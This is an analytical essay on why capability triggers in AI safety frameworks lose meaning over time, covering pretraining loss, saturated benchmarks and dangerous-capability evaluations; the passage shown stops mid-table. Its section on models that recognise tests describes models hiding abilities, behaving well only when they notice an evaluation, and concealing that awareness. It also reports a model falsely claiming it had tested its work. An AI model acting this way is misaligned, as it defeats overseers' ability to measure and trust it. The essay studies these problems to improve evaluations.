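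bits per byte = nats per token / (bytes per token × ln 2)

Suppose one developer reports 0.90 nats per token with tokens that average 3.6 bytes, and another reports 0.75 with tokens of 3.0 bytes.

- First developer: 0.90 / (3.6 × 0.693) = 0.36 bits per byte
- Second developer: 0.75 / (3.0 × 0.693) = 0.36 bits per byte

The two models predict equally well, but a limit of 0.80 nats per token would stop the second developer and not the first. Token length also affects how fast the measured loss falls, so the same progress would look a sixth slower in the second developer's figures. Kaplan considers it possible to compare slopes, but even that comparison works better in bits per byte or percentages.

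This conversion doesn't make losses comparable if they were measured on different texts. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, and one company's code may be more repetitive than the other's. A model may also have learned a company's coding habits from the rest of its code. A model predicts a file better when it is given the file's name or the other files in the project, and worse near the beginning, where there is little earlier text to use. Contamination also lowers the loss, since a model trained on the test text can partly reproduce it from memory. This makes a loss trigger fire too early, whereas a developer gaming the trigger would want it to fire late.

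A shared test would need text that no developer has seen, and an independent body to hold the text and set the format. Ivanov's method is a starting point. All of its text was newer than any tested model's knowledge, and each of its three mixes combined three datasets. The mixes agreed better than the single datasets did, which is a good reason to use several kinds of text. The sample must also be large, because the differences to be measured are small. If loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.3, estimating a model's average loss with a standard error of 0.003 takes about 10,000 documents.

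The examiner would have to run the pretrained model, or at least receive its probabilities for every token, and then confirm that the developer built its product on that model. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because companies guard their pretrained models closely. The test would also need fresh text from time to time in case the old text leaks. AI systems now write much of the world's new code, and if such code is easier to predict, fresh text would lower the loss without any gain in ability. The examiner could correct for that by testing a few older models on both the old and the new text.

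### Loss compared with compute

A pretraining-loss trigger addresses the part of trigger decay that most directly undermines a fixed compute threshold. Loss reflects better algorithms and data as soon as they improve pretraining, so the trigger could flag a frontier model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as most of the Claude models of 2026 were. It would also avoid flagging a run that used a great deal of compute for a mediocre result.

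The improvement may be smaller than this suggests. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that ability at constant compute still rises a little over half as fast as that of the best models. Ivanov's figure for constant loss is also about half. The match is partly luck, since the two studies cover different models and periods, and much of the progress in Ivanov's period came from post-training. Still, a loss threshold that replaces a compute threshold will probably decay too, as post-training improves.

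Loss is also known later than a compute figure, because it can only be measured as training proceeds, and it is harder for outsiders to check. By the time measured loss falls below a limit, the model already exists, and someone could steal or use it. A developer would therefore have to forecast the final loss from smaller runs and stop training some margin above the limit. At the rate METR found for 2026, a margin of 0.03 is about ten weeks of progress.

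These weaknesses are tolerable when loss is used to decide when to test again. A fall in loss of 0.02 or 0.03 since the last full evaluation is a reasonable signal that a pretrained model may have new abilities, and it is simpler to calculate than a fourfold rise in effective compute. Testers would still need a separate signal for post-training. Loss is a poor basis for deciding which models need safeguards before release, because that decision depends on what the finished model can do. Loss would give the same answer for o1 and GPT-4o.

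## Benchmark scores as triggers and how they run out

A score trigger fires when a model reaches a set score on a benchmark, which is a collection of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers score the finished model, so the result includes post-training gains that pretraining loss doesn't reflect. The trigger applies however much compute the developer used. If a large model sets it off, a small model distilled from it that scores as well does too. Training methods that need less compute bring more models up to the set score, but they don't let a capable model avoid the trigger.

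A score trigger is weak because its benchmark has a maximum score and can saturate. Even well below that maximum, a score of 60% can come to mean something different from what it meant when the developer chose it as the trigger.

Few companies tie safety duties to published benchmark scores. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' policies and names only two, from Magic and xAI, that rely heavily on benchmark scores.

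### Magic's 50% line

Magic, which develops coding models, has a 2024 policy that applies when, at the end of a training run, its models "exceed a threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench", a test of programming-contest problems. Magic must then add "a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations" and planned mitigations to the policy before it releases the models or develops them much further. If the evaluations aren't ready by then, it must halt development until they are.

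The threshold was just above the scores of the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench problems from April to June 2024. This was a reasonable point for a company still catching up to begin serious testing.

Models soon passed the 50% line in Magic's policy. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 65.9% for its R1 model on newer problems, and 53.1% for a distilled version with only 14 billion parameters. Few people would call a model of that size a serious threat. METR still quoted the policy with the 50% line in December 2025, when the line no longer separated frontier coding models from small ones.

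This does limited harm because the trigger only starts testing. A company that reaches it too early has to build its evaluations sooner than it needed to. But the trigger works only once, and after that Magic depends on whatever thresholds it writes into the new evaluations.

### xAI's changing numbers

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has changed its numerical criteria more than once. In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI (2025) listed example thresholds for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill. The table compares five of them with the scores of later models. VCT is a test of practical virology, WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, ProtocolQA is about faulty laboratory protocols, and Cybench consists of hacking challenges.

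| Test | Example threshold | Reference score in the draft | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15% | 22.1%, average expert virologist | 55% | 54% | 67.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 | 87% | 91% | 90.0% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 | 79% | 91% | 90.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 79%, human experts | 76% | 79% | – |
| Cybench | 30% | 35%, best model of 2024 | 43% | 53% | – |

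Existing models already scored above most of these thresholds before xAI wrote them down, so the thresholds were out of date as limits on ability. They make more sense as limits on a model with its safeguards switched on, where each refusal counts as a wrong answer. The draft says that safeguards are adequate only if Grok's performance stays within the thresholds. But such a score measures how often the model refuses, and gives little evidence of what it could do for someone who gets past the safeguards. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, points out the ambiguity between these two readings.

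In August 2025 xAI replaced the six thresholds with two others. A model may be deployed only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and lies in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to be dishonest. Both criteria concern behaviour, so an increase in a model's capability does not trigger either.

Within about a week xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) calls the model low-risk because its dangerous abilities are weaker than Grok 4's. xAI also argued that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. Both arguments may be sound, but the framework made no exception for weak models or coding models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticised xAI for not specifying what mitigation it would apply when a model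 breaches a threshold.

xAI kept both criteria in its December 2025 framework. In the version that took effect in June 2026, the rules for accepting a risk contain no scores, and xAI bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Yet xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, states that the model scores below the framework's safety thresholds on dangerous knowledge. The same model scored about three times as high as the average expert virologist on VCT. An outsider can't check the statement without knowing the thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds a similar problem across the leading companies, whose updated frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

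### Score triggers for developers behind the frontier

Score triggers are easier to use at companies whose models are well behind the best. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for such companies. Its "general capability threshold" is a list of ordinary benchmarks in mathematics, programming and question-answering, with a blank beside each for a score somewhat below the best of early 2024. A second list covers tests closer to specific dangers. Less intensive tests are enough as long as a model stays below every listed score and the developer hasn't specially trained it on biological or chemical data. If the model reaches any one of the scores, the full set of measures applies, including thorough dangerous-capability evaluations.

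Saturation matters little here, because a saturated test can still separate a model scoring 60% from one scoring 85%. This applies to HumanEval, one of the template's programming tests, on which GPT-4o already scored 91.0%. The rule also tends to produce false alarms, because one leaked or badly chosen test is enough to trigger it. METR asks developers to use smaller training runs to forecast how much compute would take them past each mark, so that they have time to prepare. After the threshold is crossed, the template switches to other signals, either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months since the last evaluation.

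G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, compares models instead of setting a fixed score. If its model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below a capability threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. The rule stays usable as tests change, provided both models are given the same test under the same conditions. It becomes unreliable near the top of the scale, where small differences in score are mostly noise. Grok 4.6 scored slightly lower than Grok 4.5 on WMDP-Bio (90.0% against 90.9%) but higher on VCT (67.4% against 65.5%). A company that looked only at WMDP-Bio would presume that the newer model is no more dangerous than the older one.

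### Why the same score stops meaning the same thing

Between April and August 2026, Grok's score on VCT rose by 13 points, while its score on WMDP-Bio fell by one. Most likely, WMDP-Bio was saturated, so the score could not rise to reflect what the newer model had learned. It seems much less likely that the model had learned a good deal of practical virology and nothing else about biology.

A score can also stall below 100% because some questions are wrong. If a share e of the questions has faulty answers, and a perfect model matches a faulty answer with probability g, the highest score it can expect is

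s = (1 − e) + e × g

If a tenth of a test's questions are faulty and each question has four options, a model that answers every sound question correctly and guesses on the faulty ones would score about 92.5%. A trigger set at 95% on such a test would probably never fire, however capable the model is.

OpenAI measured this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and explained in February 2026 why it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions. These flawed tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a capable model would struggle to score far above 84% honestly.

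OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory. If a model has memorised the answers to a share m of a test and would solve a share a of the rest, it scores m + (1 − m) × a. A model that has memorised a fifth of the answers and would solve 40% of the rest therefore scores 52%, which is above Magic's 50% threshold. On a test with many faulty tasks, leaked answers may be the main way to reach the highest scores. LiveCodeBench has some protection because it keeps adding dated problems, so testers can limit a test to those published after a model's training. But the score then depends on the date range, and Magic doesn't specify one for its threshold.

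Even when no test questions leak, developers train for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI found faster progress with reasoning models on three measures, all weighted towards mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted these fields, where a computer can check answers automatically. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models taking it get five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The comparison is weak evidence, since WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Still, a trigger based on a mathematics score would have fired early relative to a danger that depends on less heavily trained skills.

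Testing conditions can move a score by as much as a new model does. In the tests for Grok 4.6's model card, the model scored 53.0% on an electronics benchmark at one thinking-effort setting and 60.0% at a higher one. For xAI's reference score of 35% on Cybench, a challenge counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. By that standard, a model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve about 40% of challenges. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports dangerous-capability scores for a single agent, although customers can also run the model as a team of agents. If a threshold doesn't specify the number of attempts, the tools and the effort setting, testers can change the result by choosing them.

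Sometimes there are good reasons to change a benchmark's scoring rule. One MASK question asks a model to play a marketing assistant at a zoo and then asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The original grading counts a playful answer as a lie. For Grok 4.6, xAI used a version that no longer counts obvious role-play, and reported a dishonesty rate of 1.9%. Grok 4.20 had scored 27% on a different modification of the test. Nobody can tell from these figures how much more honest the model became. A limit of 50% chosen for the old grading would also be almost meaningless under the new one.

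OpenAI had a related problem when testing whether models produce forbidden content. Its standard tests had become "relatively saturated", so it built a harder set from cases its existing models handled badly. Models score worse on the new set by design, so any limit written for the old set needs a new number.

### How quickly a hard test fills up

Developers could avoid some of these problems by choosing a test that seems far beyond current models, but such tests no longer last several years as they used to. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of it. The writer Benjamin Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters did, predicted a score of 32% at the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by that September.

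The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues reported 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The size of the last increase in scores makes advance warning difficult. A developer with a warning at 25% and a trigger at 35% would have seen leading models score just under the warning level, and then a single release score far above the trigger. A fixed gap between the two levels only gives time to prepare if testers also measure the model during training.

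### Measuring how long a task models can do

METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and how often a model succeeds at them. It then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through one half. In simplified form,

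p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t hours, h is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls with length. A trigger could then use a meaningful figure, such as a horizon of one working week, and stay in force while individual tasks come and go.

The scale has no upper limit, but few long tasks are available to test models on. Version 1.1 of the task suite, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, to be at least 16 hours, with a wide uncertainty interval.

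A made-up case shows why the interval gets so wide. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of 31 tasks that each take people 16 hours, and that β is 0.5. The formula gives a horizon of 36 hours. But with so few tasks, the success rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. At 51% the horizon would be 17 hours, and at 69% it would be 79 hours. Luck on two or three tasks could decide whether a trigger at 40 hours fires.

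Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive to make. To time a 40-hour task, METR has to pay a skilled person for a week, or several people if it wants a reliable average. As long as horizons keep doubling within months, a new set of tasks may be too short soon after it is ready.

### A mark that is too low and a test that is too easy

Magic's threshold and WMDP-Bio fail in different ways. Magic's threshold was low relative to any serious danger, so models reached it early and triggered false alarms. A developer can fix this fairly easily by raising the threshold, or by keeping it as a first filter and adding a more demanding test after it.

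Raising the threshold doesn't help when a test is too easy to measure the dangerous level of capability. No score on WMDP-Bio separates a model that knows the textbook facts from one that could guide a novice through building a weapon. Grok 4, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 all scored above 85% on it, so raising xAI's example threshold from 65% to 85% would have made no difference for them. Raising it to 95% would have exempted all three, and perhaps every later model too, if faulty questions keep the maximum score below 95%.

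VCT has more room to register improvement, since a score of 67.4% leaves about a third of the scale unused. But xAI hasn't published the score at which it would consider a model dangerous, and a threshold of 80%, for example, would be a guess unless someone compares VCT scores with how much models help people in practice.

Easy tests remain useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities in weak models. If a model gets only 40% on WMDP-Bio after testers have made a real effort to draw out its abilities, it very probably can't guide anyone through making a biological weapon. METR's template and G42's rule both use benchmarks this way.

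## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the problem of ruling danger out

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers start from a particular harm and work back to something they can measure. They may use ordinary benchmarks, but a developer's decision depends on the whole chain of reasoning rather than on one score.

### From a threat to a decision

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the large developers build this chain. In biology, testers and outside specialists first write down a threat scenario, such as someone with basic scientific training and a modest budget trying to make a known pathogen. They then ask what usually stops such a person. One plausible bottleneck is laboratory troubleshooting, which means working out why a cell culture died or a procedure produced nothing. It is hard to learn from textbooks, and most people learn it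 from colleagues.

The next step is to choose a task that requires the skill but is safe to set. One example is VCT, the virology test on which xAI reports its scores. Testers also need a human baseline. Expert virologists average 22.1% on VCT, though that number depends on how much time they had, whether they could look things up and whether they were paid to try hard. Testers can use this baseline to set a cut-off, because if a model does much worse than the experts, a novice who relies on it probably still lacks the skill.

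To keep refusals from lowering the score, developers test "low-refusal" versions of their models, with most of the safety training left out, and sometimes fine-tune them further on relevant material. How much of this elicitation is appropriate depends on the attacker in the scenario. A state laboratory could retrain a stolen model, while a lone novice would mostly copy prompts from the internet.

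The last step is to judge what the results mean. Grok 4.6's VCT score, about three times the expert average, suggests that troubleshooting is no longer a bottleneck. The score doesn't show that a novice with Grok could make a weapon, since the novice would also need materials, equipment and hands-on skill. The Forum notes that developers may separate the people who run the tests from those who decide how to respond to the results.

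Every step can go wrong, and the choice of bottleneck is probably the most fragile, because a model that fails the test might still help in a way nobody tested. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons now depends on a particular bottleneck, whether a model could replace rare expert talent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this leaves out every other way a model might help someone build such a weapon.

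### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | What testers do | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Put fixed questions to the model and score the answers automatically | Days, cheap to repeat |
| Agent task | Give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a test network | Days to about two weeks, plus the work of building the environment |
| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge its quality | Days to about two weeks, plus scarce and expensive experts |
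| Controlled trial | Give some people the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare results | Often months, and very expensive |

The first three kinds of evaluation measure what the model itself can do. The capability thresholds for novices concern uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do, and only a controlled trial measures that. Such a trial would be the natural basis for a trigger if it were quicker and more precise.

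From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work similar to that needed to build a virus. Four of those with access to language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6%). Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models raised the success rate 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered the novices' success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

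By the time the results came out in February 2026, the models in the trial were no longer the best available. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a laboratory trial it supported, which produced ambiguous results. Anthropic says such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

Trials also differ from real attacks in ways that are hard to correct for. Participants get a working laboratory and a clear goal, which an attacker may lack, but they work on harmless substitutes. The Forum suggests running trials only occasionally and using them to calibrate the cheaper tests. If novices gain nothing from a model with a certain VCT score, later models with lower scores probably won't help them either. This is sensible, but the calibration can stop being valid when models gain a new ability, such as guiding someone by video.

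### Why failure is more informative than success

Most of these tests are used to rule out danger. Testers choose a proxy task that is easier than the dangerous act, so that any model capable of the act should also pass the test. A model that fails is therefore very likely safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because the real act is harder.

The argument can be put in terms of probability. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a model has the dangerous ability. Let s be the chance that a model with the ability passes, and f the chance that a model without it passes. Then

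P(dangerous | pass) = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

P(dangerous | fail) = p × (1 − s) / (p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

Suppose p is 20% and s is 98%. As ordinary skill improves, more models pass without having the dangerous ability, so f rises.

| f | Share of models that fail | Probability of danger after failing | Probability of danger after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 1.2% | 29% |
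| 80% | 16% | 2.4% | 23% |
| 95% | 4% | 9.1% | 21% |

In the first row, about a third of the models fail the test, which almost rules out danger for them. In the last row, hardly any fail, and passing raises the probability of danger only from 20% to 21%. Dangerous models pass as reliably as before, but nearly all the other models now pass too, so the test barely separates the two groups.

Developers would then need a second kind of test, one that only a dangerous model could pass. Such a test is sometimes possible in cybersecurity. OpenAI settled its doubts about Astra when the model took over a hardened operating system in front of experts, which is very close to the harm itself. In biology, the equivalent test would be to ask a novice to build a working weapon with a model's help, which would be illegal and immoral. This leaves a wide range of ability, beyond what the easy tests can measure,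 where testers can neither show that a model is dangerous nor rule it out.

### Two years of models in doubt

Anthropic reached this range in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In one of its trials, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those by people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had ruled out the threshold for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. It never determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution, including tighter security and programs called classifiers that block dangerous exchanges.

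Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning level for help with such weapons. Within about three months, three leading developers had each released a model whose biological danger they could not confidently rule out.

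In February 2026 Anthropic explained why its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to argue that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but a company can't make that case well when it is unsure whether its model has crossed the threshold.

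Tests of AI research ability also became less useful for ruling danger out. Anthropic's threshold at the time was the ability to do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. According to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), Anthropic knew when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that later models would come close to this threshold, so it promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by those models. By the time Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in February 2026, most of the automated tests meant to rule the ability out could no longer do so. Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 16 employees instead. None of them thought that three months of improvements to the model's tools would enable it to replace an entry-level researcher.

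The survey had advantages over a saturated test, because the respondents used the model on the work in question and could see where it went wrong. But it covered only 16 people, and even if they had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to about 17% of the staff disagreeing. Their employer would also have had to take on expensive duties if they had answered differently. Outsiders can check such a judgement only if they see the reasoning behind it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of the same month, and published separate reviews of the text it first received and of the changes it expected.

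Anthropic has since relied more on trends, outside testing and lists of failures. Its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model wrongly claiming to have tested its work from end to end, and reporting a software release as healthy without checking properly. Anthropic concluded that the model was still well below the company's engineers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated by August. Lists of failures are limited as evidence because a developer can fix the listed faults one by one without anyone knowing how many fixes would take the model across the threshold.

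The June card treats Mythos 5 as able to help with known biological weapons. It places the model below the threshold for novel ones, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also states that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, reaches the same conclusions about known and novel weapons, again with some uncertainty about the novel ones.

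In the September card's test of manipulating public opinion, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the people being manipulated were simulated. Both are good reasons, but if a low score counts as evidence of safety and a high score counts as inconclusive, the test can't trigger anything on its own. In biology, Anthropic avoided this problem by treating failure to rule out the danger as a reason to add safeguards.

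The November card for Mythos 5.2, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes a more ambitious exercise. Teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated how new its ideas were.

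Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what kind of number would have crossed it. The objection is strong. The model clearly saved specialists a great deal of time but still produced weak plans, and a reader can't tell whether the time saved or the quality of the plans would have to change to cross the threshold, or by how much.

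### How long a negative result lasts

After a developer tests and releases a model, people keep finding better ways to use it, such as writing better prompts, connecting it to new tools and letting it work for longer. This can create an elicitation gap, which is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what someone else could get it to do. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found that small compute budgets understate cyber skills. The Forum therefore advises developers to allow for better techniques, or to treat a result as valid only for a limited time.

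Suppose a model scores 25% on a test, experts consider 40% worrying, and users' improving techniques add two points a month to the score. The negative result no longer holds after seven and a half months, even though nobody has changed the model. In practice, the rate of improvement is rarely known in advance, and it may jump when someone releases a new tool.

An expired result is less serious for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, since the developer can test it again and add safeguards. The developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded, so a downloadable model needs to pass by a wider margin. It also needs testing alongside other models, because an attacker could combine one that is good at ideas with another that is good at practical detail. Developers usually test models one at a time.

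Timing can also cause errors before release. When a launch is near, testers may start on an unfinished version of the model, and later training can add abilities they never saw. The Forum reports that developers are exploring ways to check that the final version hasn't changed too much from the one tested, but that these methods aren't yet reliable.

### Models that recognise a test

A low score can also be misleading because the model noticed the test. OpenAI finds that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). This affects tests of ability and tests of intent differently.

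A developer needs a low score to rule danger out, but a model that recognises a test can score low by hiding an ability it has. Testers can reduce this problem by fine-tuning the model to do well on the task. Recognising a test doesn't undermine a high score, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. Evidence about intent is less reliable than evidence about ability, since a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Apollo Research (2026) adds that more capable models are likely to be better at concealing that they have recognised a test.

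The UK AI Security Institute, which published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In one test, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was being tested, how often it acted differently as a result, or how often it has the same thought during ordinary work. If it wondered about this nearly all the time, wondering would not help it tell a test from real use.

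The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter definition. Investigators read the model's internal states, and a judge model counted only cases where awareness of a test was connected to a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts in an automated audit met this definition, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 29%, 43% and 96% figures count different things, so together they do not show a trend.

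cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The size of the effect makes a large difference. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, and that recognising a test suppresses all misbehaviour in 43% of them. If the other runs are typical, the rate without recognition would be 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%. If recognition had the same effect in 96% of runs, the rate would be 25%. The first correction is tolerable, while the second would make the test almost worthless as evidence of safety.

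Even the smaller correction may be too optimistic, because the other runs may not be typical. In Mythos Preview, awareness of being tested was highest in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as resisting shutdown. Developers can try to make test environments more realistic, since an inconsistent file or tool response can reveal a test. They can also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see what changes, as Anthropic tried with Mythos 5. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

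### What precaution costs

Despite these problems, there is a strong case that dangerous-capability evaluations are the right kind of trigger, because they test directly for the ability to cause harm. Like benchmark triggers, they apply to a model regardless of how it gained its abilities. As algorithms improve and more models reach the threshold, the trigger is meant to catch them.

Their defenders can also argue that ambiguity isn't a failure, because a developer that can't rule out that its model could help build a weapon should add safeguards without waiting for proof. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all taken this approach in biology. It has worked tolerably well there. Anthropic found ASL-3 feasible at reasonable cost, and says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers.

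Safeguards mostly interrupt harmless users. Fable is the version of each Mythos model that Anthropic offers to everyone, with extra safeguards. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, these safeguards sent queries on some topics to a weaker model. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). At a rate of 4%, a million sessions would include 40,000 interruptions. If one session in 100,000 came from an attacker, at most ten of those interruptions would stop one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

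Some of the barred work is valuable. Anthropic's own example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Researchers can apply for the less restricted Mythos version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the restrictions are less of an obstacle for those who pass the vetting.

Safeguards that stay on for every model can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This happened even though the trigger that called for the classifiers had worked as intended at the start of that period.

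Whether precaution is a good answer to doubt depends on what the safeguard costs. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the harm a safeguard would prevent if it is, and K the cost of the safeguard. The safeguard is worth having if

p × L > K

Suppose L is 100 and the tests leave p anywhere between 5% and 50%. A classifier that costs 2 is worthwhile across the whole range, so better tests wouldn't change the decision. Halting development at a cost of 30 is worthwhile only if p is above 30%, and the tests can't show whether it is.

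When almost every new frontier model might be dangerous, requiring an easy safeguard as a precaution in practice becomes a rule for all of them. That may be a good rule, but developers don't need an elaborate evaluation to apply it. They still need one for more demanding duties, such as a halt or security against the most capable states. A report by the research organisation RAND, cited by Anthropic, describes that level of security as "currently not possible".

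Anthropic, for example, restructured its commitments in February 2026 and gave three reasons: the zone of ambiguity, political resistance to regulation, and requirements that no company could meet alone. It had accepted precaution while the safeguards were affordable, and it loosened the rule before the expensive ones fell due. A developer could make such a retreat harder by stating in advance how probable a danger must be before it pays for each safeguard. Testers would then have to estimate p, which Mowshowitz would also need to judge how close Mythos 5.2 came to the threshold for novel weapons.

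## Linked scales and tests that adapt

Models outgrow tests, and when testers replace a test, they can't simply carry over its cut-off score, because nobody knows in advance whether scoring 50% on the new test takes more or less ability than scoring 50% on the old one. In late June 2026, the testing lab Irregular released a benchmark of offensive hacking tasks, such as running code on a remote machine and reaching a restricted network. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes it as part of an industry-wide redesign of cyber tests.

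Examination boards have a similar problem every year, because each group of pupils sits a different paper. They can set the pass mark on a scale of ability and then work out the equivalent mark on each paper. The statistical method for this, item response theory, puts test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions on one scale, so the cut-off can stay the same even if testers replace every question.

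### How precisely a test measures

In the version most common in AI research, the chance P of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which determines how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model three units above has 95%.

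The information in a question, which measures how much it narrows down the model's ability, is

a² × P × (1 − P)

The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions. A question gives the most information when the chance of a correct answer, P, is 50%, and the information drops quickly as the test becomes too easy.

| Chance of a correct answer | Information, compared with the best case | Questions needed to match 100 ideal ones |
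|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100 |
| 80% | 64% | 156 |
| 95% | 19% | 526 |
| 99% | 4% | 2,525 |

A saturated test of 500 questions, on which a model scores 99%, measures that model about as well as 20 questions of the right difficulty would. A test that is far too hard is just as bad, since P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, is the same at 1% as at 99%. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* similarly treats benchmarks as instruments that are accurate over only part of their range.

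### Placing a new test on an old scale

Suppose every question on test A has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and a framework sets its cut-off at an ability of 3, which corresponds to a score of about 95% on test A. As models get close to the cut-off, testers write test B, with 100 harder questions, and give it to two older models that have already taken test A. A new model then takes both tests.

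| | Test A | Test B | Ability |
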